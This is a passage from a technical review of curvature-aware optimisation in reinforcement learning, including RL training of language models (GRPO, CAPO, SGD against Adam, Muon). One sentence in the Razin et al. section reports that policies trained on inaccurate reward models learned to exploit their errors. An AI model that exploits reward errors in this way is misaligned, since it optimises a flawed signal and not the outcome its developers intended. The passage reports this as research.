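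### Equal tuning and equal time

None of the three comparisons from 2026 clearly shows a gain from curvature when all methods are tuned equally. Huo and colleagues came closest, because they searched for good settings for every method on every task, but the rank-1 method had a damping constant to tune that the plain-gradient and Adam baselines lacked. The search ranges may also have limited the competing methods. On HalfCheetah, where the rank-1 method had its largest lead, the best step sizes for conjugate gradients (0.9) and K-FAC (0.001) were the largest in their stated ranges, so larger steps might have done better.

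Chen used the default settings of a public SAC implementation for both SAC and EQUIP, which isolates the effect of the added procedure. But Chen also searched over EQUIP's additional settings, trying five mixing weights, four ranges for the curvature weights and several refresh schedules on Ant and Swimmer. Chen did no comparable search for SAC. A different learning rate or entropy bonus for SAC might have closed a gap of a few per cent, though probably not the gap on Walker2d.

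Weak baselines are a separate problem. In Chen's experiments, SAC scored 8,875 on a version of HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps. The best of Huo and colleagues' five methods scored 2,936 on their version after 5 million steps. An improvement to a method that learns this slowly may not carry over to a stronger one.

Some of these methods take less computing time than the size of the Hessian suggests. The rank-1 update adds only a few vector operations. EQUIP with 32 directions and a refresh every 64 updates needs half a Hessian-vector product per actor update. Each product takes roughly as long as two or three gradients, so EQUIP adds the time of 1 to 1.5 actor gradients per actor update, in an algorithm that also trains two critics at every update. In a comparison at equal computing time, the gain on Walker2d could plausibly remain, but the gains of 1 to 2 per cent on Swimmer and Pusher would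 probably disappear.

Chen did not compare running times, because the experiments ran on a mixture of processors. A fair test would also include a version of SAC that uses the extra computing time in another way. REDQ, for example, uses it for more critics and more frequent updates, which also reduces the amount of experience needed. For an agent that learns on a real robot, the relevant question is which use of computing time saves the most data.

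The evidence also covers a narrow range of network sizes. The clearest improvements in Manivannan and Venkataraman's study were for policies with 8 and 32 parameters. EQUIP's actors had about 70,000 to 160,000 parameters and took a compact description of the robot's state as input in every task. ACKTR's older Atari results are the main evidence here for larger networks that learn from images.

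## What is known about curvature when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Most of the evidence about curvature in language-model training comes from bounds and proxies, and none of the studies in this section measures the Hessian of J for a whole language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even Hessian-vector products take a lot of computation when each sample is a long answer from a large model.

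A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token with a softmax over its vocabulary. During reinforcement learning, it samples answers to a prompt. Each complete answer receives a reward from either a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people prefer) or an automatic checker that compares the result with a known solution. Writing a token only adds it to the text, so we can treat a complete answer as a single action. Each prompt is then a one-state problem like the two-action example, but with far more actions and with parameters that all prompts share.

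Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm for this setting. It has no critic. Instead it samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and computes each answer's advantage as

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

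### Low reward variance makes the objective flat

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the objective is flat when the reward has low variance over the answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt, however accurately the reward model ranks those answers.

The main idea fits in one line. Subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient, so ∇J = E[(r − J)∇log π], and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

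‖∇J‖ ≤ √V · √E‖∇log π‖².

In the two-action example, the two sides are equal. The bound that Razin and colleagues use also covers the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model, which they count as part of the reward:

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6M^(1/3) · L · B · V^(1/3).

Here L is the maximum length of an answer, B limits how fast the logits change with the parameters, and M limits the size of the reward. The proof splits the answers by how far their reward is from the average. Answers with rewards far from the average must be rare if V is small, so they contribute little. The remaining answers have nearly equal rewards, so the choice of token among them makes little difference. The cube root makes this bound weaker than the first one when V is small, but the conclusion is the same.

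An accurate reward model can still produce this flatness, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Suppose a language model gives answers A and B with a probability of about ½ each, and the best answer, C, once in a million samples. One reward model correctly orders A, B and C, with rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 1. Another gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, which wrongly puts B above C. The slope of the expected reward with respect to B's logit is about 0.0025 with the first reward model and 0.25 with the second. The less accurate reward model therefore shifts the policy from A to B about 100 times as fast, although it would never lead the policy to C.

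The curvature is small for the same reason. With a whole answer as one action, the Hessian has no cross terms, and for a single prompt without the penalty it is

H = E[ (r − J)(∇log π∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π) ].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality again, H also shrinks at least as fast as √V if the derivatives of log π are bounded. The same holds for every higher derivative. A region of low reward variance is therefore a plateau where neither the gradient nor the Hessian gives a strong direction of improvement.

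Razin and colleagues prove that V can grow only slowly while it is low, which rules out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly during training. With exact gradients and very small steps, the training time (the step size times the number of updates) needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). This bound holds for the true reward as well as the one used for training.

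The constant in this theorem is tiny. For answers of up to 500 tokens, B = 1, V = 10⁻⁶ and a step size of 10⁻⁶, the theorem guarantees only that raising the expected reward by 0.1 takes at least 0.55 updates. The theorem shows how the delay depends on V, but it can't be used to predict how long training will take.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human preferences to supply the "true" reward. They then trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a seventh reward by compressing the true one, which kept its ranking of the answers but brought their scores closer together. The table shows four of the seven rewards, scaled to a common range.

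| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their errors.

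Across the five weaker reward models and the compressed true reward, the variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the training reward after one pass. This is partly to be expected, since a reward that varies more between answers can increase more. The correlation of 0.83 with the increase in the true reward is better evidence. Accuracy alone had a correlation of −0.40, while an average of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. Six rewards are a small sample, but the results agree with the theory.

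The main experiments used RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by it removes the problem when variance is low because the reward model gives common answers nearly equal scores. In the example with answers A, B and C, GRPO would make updates of the same size with either reward model, as long as its group contained only A and B. But if variance is low because the language model almost never finds a correct answer, most groups contain none, and there are no differences in reward to rescale. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but only to compare public reward models across different language models, which does not separate the two cases.

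### GRPO's division as a curvature adjustment

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards as a step size that adapts to curvature. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the reward variance is V = p(1 − p). For softmax policies with linear logits and one correct answer per prompt, they prove that the curvature of that prompt's objective is at most 4X²V, where X measures the size of the input features. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves therefore have low curvature, so a larger step is safe.

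A prompt with only two possible answers shows how much GRPO changes the update. The table gives the change in the logit difference with exact gradients and a step size of 1.

| Success probability | Plain gradient (V) | GRPO (√V) | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

GRPO is halfway between the plain gradient and the natural gradient. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the plain gradient step shrinks by a factor of 25 and the GRPO step by a factor of 5, while the natural gradient step stays the same. GRPO therefore makes the softmax plateau less severe but doesn't remove it.

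The curvature bound is proportional to V, so we might expect to divide by V instead of the standard deviation, √V. Ge and colleagues justify √V with a looser bound that holds everywhere within reach of a GRPO step. But their lemmas would also justify dividing by V with a suitable constant, because V changes by at most a factor of e when the parameters move a distance of 1/(2X). In the two-answer case, dividing by V would give the natural gradient. The theory therefore shows that dividing by √V is safe, but not that it is the best choice.

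They also prove that GRPO's upper bound on the squared gradient is C times that of REINFORCE, where C is 2.5 times the average standard deviation over prompts and updates. The proof assumes that updates for different prompts do not interfere. GRPO's bound is smaller when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. With the step sizes in the two theorems, GRPO also takes longer steps than REINFORCE below 0.4, so the benefit comes from taking longer steps where the curvature is low.

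Ge and colleagues tested the link with curvature using the diagonal of the Fisher matrix as a proxy, which they estimated for each prompt from the squared gradient of the log-probability of a sampled answer. The proxy was positively associated with reward variance when they measured both at the same point in training, but not at different points. This is indirect evidence about the Hessian of J, because the Fisher matrix does not contain the rewards, and a prompt on which the model is unsure could have both a large Fisher matrix and varied rewards without one causing the other.

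### When the division helps

Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE and with a version that divides by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. A fourth method, IS-GRPO, chooses prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

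| Model and problems | GRPO | Batch-wide division | REINFORCE | IS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K (easier part) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% | – |
| 1.5B, GSM8K (harder part) | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% | – |
| 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% | – |
| 7B, MATH levels 1–5 | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 87.1% |

GRPO performed better in the 1.5B experiments, even though all methods used the learning rate that was best for REINFORCE. The gain appeared only after about 100 updates, once the success rates of different prompts had spread out. C was already below 1 before then, so meeting the theorem's condition does not guarantee a visible gain.

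The gain from normalisation vanished at 7 billion parameters. The larger model solved 68 per cent of its training problems at the start, which left few prompts with mixed results. In another 7B run, on harder problems, GRPO scored about 6 percentage points higher than REINFORCE on a separate test. That run had only one seed and a small test set, but it suggests that problem difficulty matters more than model size.

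Sampling also limits how far GRPO can adapt to curvature. In a group of eight answers with mixed results, between one and seven are correct, so the estimated standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5. GRPO can therefore weight one prompt at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. For p = 0.01, the exact formula would multiply the gradient by 10, but about 92 per cent of groups contain no correct answer, and most of the rest have their gradient multiplied by only about 3.

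IS-GRPO's lead at 7B is not evidence for a curvature effect either. In theory, its choice of prompts cancels the division on average, so its expected update points in the same direction as REINFORCE's. It probably leads because it stops using samples on problems the model has already solved.

### Filtering out tokens before the update

Another approach, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), uses a curvature estimate to decide which data to leave out (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*). It models only the last layer of the network, which turns a vector h into one logit per token.

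1. For every token in the batch, compute the last-layer gradient and the step that Adam would take from that token alone.
2. Use the last-layer gradient and Hessian to predict how much this step would change J.
3. Use the last-layer Fisher matrix to predict the KL divergence between the old and new policies.
4. Discard the token if the predicted change in J is outside a set range or the predicted KL divergence is too large.
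5. Make an ordinary GRPO update of the whole network with the remaining tokens.

CAPO computes curvature only along the proposed step, which takes a few products of vectors. It never builds the full curvature matrices, which would be too large even for the last layer, with its more than 100 million parameters. For a single token, the predicted KL divergence is ½c², where c is the first-order change in that token's log-probability.

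A plain gradient step with learning rate α shows which tokens the filter would remove. In that case

c = αA · ‖e − π‖² · ‖h‖²,

where π is the vector of token probabilities and e has a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. If there are only two possible tokens, ‖e − π‖² is 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.96 for one with probability 0.01. The filter therefore mostly removes unlikely tokens with large advantages. CAPO models Adam instead, which changes the formula, but a simpler rule based on probability and advantage might achieve much of the same effect.

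Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, using both standard GRPO settings and aggressive ones with 5 times the learning rate and one-twelfth the batch size. With the aggressive settings, GRPO, REINFORCE and another variant of GRPO learned quickly, but their accuracy then collapsed to below that of the original model. CAPO remained stable with the same settings, and discarded at most about 8 per cent of tokens early in training and less than 2 per cent later.

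CAPO needed 30 times fewer sampled answers than standard GRPO on MATH, and 9 times fewer on an average of eight test sets. The savings come mainly from the aggressive settings, while the filter prevents the collapse. If progress per update were proportional to the learning rate, those settings alone would reduce the number of answers by a factor of 60. The comparison does not show how much GRPO could save with settings between the two extremes.

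The experiments provide good evidence that removing a few tokens can stabilise training, but weaker evidence that the curvature estimate is accurate. The last-layer Hessian omits the other layers. It also omits the cross terms between tokens, which matter when an early step in a solution is useful only if later steps are right. The predicted KL divergence was much higher in the runs that collapsed, but it depends on step size as well as the Fisher matrix.

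Melo and colleagues also prove that CAPO never lowers J if its thresholds are suitable. The theorem assumes that CAPO uses the true changes in J and the policy rather than the last-layer predictions. Its error term contains 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite for γ = 1, the discount factor that GRPO effectively uses. The guarantee therefore does not cover the experiments.

### Do updates avoid directions of high curvature?

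Reinforcement learning changes fewer of a language model's stored weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights.

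Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the geometry of the pretrained model. They argue that each update can change the policy only slightly, and that the model's structure steers this change towards directions of low curvature. They say that measuring the curvature directly would take too much computation, so they use "principal weights" as a proxy for high curvature. To find these weights, they approximate each weight matrix by keeping only its largest singular values, then select the largest entries of the approximation. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights severely damages a model's reasoning.

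The weights that reinforcement learning changed overlapped with the principal weights less than chance would predict, but rounding could produce the same result. The models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds larger numbers more coarsely. Adding 0.0001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. Principal weights tend to be large, so changes to them are more likely to be lost to rounding.

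Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap fell further when they excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix. This does not rule out rounding, because the remaining principal weights are larger, and rounding hides more updates in larger weights. They acknowledge that rounding amplifies the pattern and showed that most of the apparent sparsity disappears at a higher learning rate. But they argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause, since the training software keeps the optimiser's records in 32-bit precision.

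They also multiplied the weights of some layers by rotation matrices in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged. In those layers, the sets of weights that different runs changed then overlapped no more than expected by chance. This shows that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but not that curvature is the cause, because a rotation leaves the eigenvalues of the Hessian unchanged and only changes which weights each eigenvector involves.

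In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. A second experiment compared LoRA, the standard method for training small added matrices instead of the full network, with PiSSA, which starts these matrices from the principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

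Updating along directions of high curvature would explain the early collapse at high learning rates, but a larger effective step could also cause it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that principal weights are poor targets for reinforcement learning, but only suggestive evidence about the Hessian.

The conclusion also seems to conflict with Schneider and colleagues' finding that the gradients of small PPO and SAC agents lie disproportionately in the directions of highest curvature. Both findings could be true, because Schneider and colleagues measured individual gradients, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured the total change over training. Gradients in steep directions often change sign from one update to the next, so they can cancel over a long run while small, consistent steps in flatter directions add up. The starting points also differ, since a pretrained language model begins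 with a much better policy than a robot controller with random weights.

### Whether Adam is necessary

Adam gives each parameter its own step size, which should help most when curvature varies widely between parameters. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all parameters and usually performs poorly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning of large language models. But Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD works well in reinforcement learning.

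Three models were trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, using four optimisers. AdamW is a common version of Adam, and RMSProp is roughly Adam without momentum. The table shows the average score on six test sets, with a limit of about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer.

| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
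| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD matched or beat AdamW in five of the six comparisons, though it needed a much higher learning rate. It also beat AdamW on programming tasks and did about as well with PPO. In a longer run of 500 updates on a collection of puzzles, SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower than AdamW. SGD stores less information per parameter, which saved 15.7 gigabytes of memory for the 1.7B model.

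Most of the differences in the table are too small to rank the optimisers. Two of the six test sets have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either raises the average by 0.6 points. These two sets account for the entire 8.7-point gap between SGD with and without momentum in the first row. The results still show that Adam has no large advantage in these runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that parameters need more similar step sizes in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and the standard deviation of this divisor across parameters was 22 times lower in reinforcement learning. But the divisors were also smaller overall. Making every divisor 22 times smaller would lower the standard deviation by the same factor without changing the relative differences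 between the step sizes that parameters need. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure. Squared gradients are also only a proxy for curvature.

Their second explanation concerns momentum, the running average of past gradients. The cosine similarity between this average and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to the loss landscape changing as the policy generates new data, which would make old gradients misleading.

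Sampling noise would produce the same result. Suppose the landscape does not change and the noise in each gradient has 1,000 times the squared length of the true gradient. With a standard momentum setting of 0.9, the expected cosine is still only about 0.004. Momentum would do no harm in that case, because averaging brings the update closer to the true gradient. Much larger batches could separate the two explanations, since they would reduce the noise but not the change in the landscape.

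SGD also changed far fewer stored weights than AdamW. For Qwen3-8B, 99.99 per cent stayed the same with SGD, compared with 91 per cent with AdamW. These counts ignore any change below 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues criticise such fixed thresholds, because the smallest change that bfloat16 can store depends on the size of the weight. Adam enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, so more of those steps are big enough to change the stored weight after rounding. The good results with SGD suggest that many of these extra changes contribute little to accuracy.

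### Muon and the size of the step

Muon is an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, whose singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, and replaces every singular value with approximately 1, so the update is roughly proportional to UVᵀ. If M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the update gives all three directions roughly equal weight. Muon does this with a few matrix multiplications, without computing the full decomposition.

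Whether Muon is a second-order method depends on the definition. If M has full row rank, the update can also be written as

UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M,

which has the same form as a Newton or natural-gradient step, a matrix times a gradient. The matrix even resembles one of the two factors in K-FAC. But MMᵀ contains only first derivatives. It approximates neither the Hessian nor the average over samples that defines the Fisher matrix. If every entry of a layer's gradient doubles while the curvature stays the same, a Newton step doubles but Muon's step does not change.

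In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Muon on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that require many actions and give a reward only at the end. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters using GRPO and two variants, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that also give credit to individual actions.

Compared with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Muon at a high learning rate raised the smallest model's success rate late in training by 11 percentage points with GRPO, 24 with GiGPO and 11 with GraphGPO. The results varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations of 12, 16 and 6 points respectively.

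The advantage nearly disappeared when AdamW had a better learning rate. The table shows results for the 3B model with GraphGPO. The third column is the success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning raises it.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Average success | Late success | First test with at least 75% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 10⁻⁶ | 79.2% | 94.5% | update 65 |
| AdamW | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 85.3% | 94.0% | update 40 |
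| Muon | 10⁻⁵ | 80.4% | 93.0% | update 60 |
| Muon | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 85.6% | 93.6% | update 30 |

The two optimisers define their learning rates differently, so Ruan and colleagues measured how far each one moved the weights. Muon's updates at its higher learning rate were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When they reduced Muon's updates to the same size as AdamW's, the gain in late success disappeared, so equalising the singular values did not help by itself.

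Muon may still have made large steps safer. If AdamW's updates grow in proportion to its learning rate, updates 3.53 times as large correspond to a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. With GiGPO on the smallest model, AdamW did well but inconsistently at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and lost nearly all its success at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above. Muon was stable with updates close to the size at which AdamW failed. The size and singular values of the updates do not show whether Muon moved in directions of lower curvature.

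Other studies of Muon in reinforcement learning have been less favourable. Ruan and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues, who attributed Muon's failures on automatically checked problems to the way it handles noise. Directions with small singular values may contain mostly sampling noise, and Muon gives them as much weight as the rest. These directions may not be equally noisy in a household task with many actions and a mathematics problem with a single answer, so results from one kind of task may not hold for the other.
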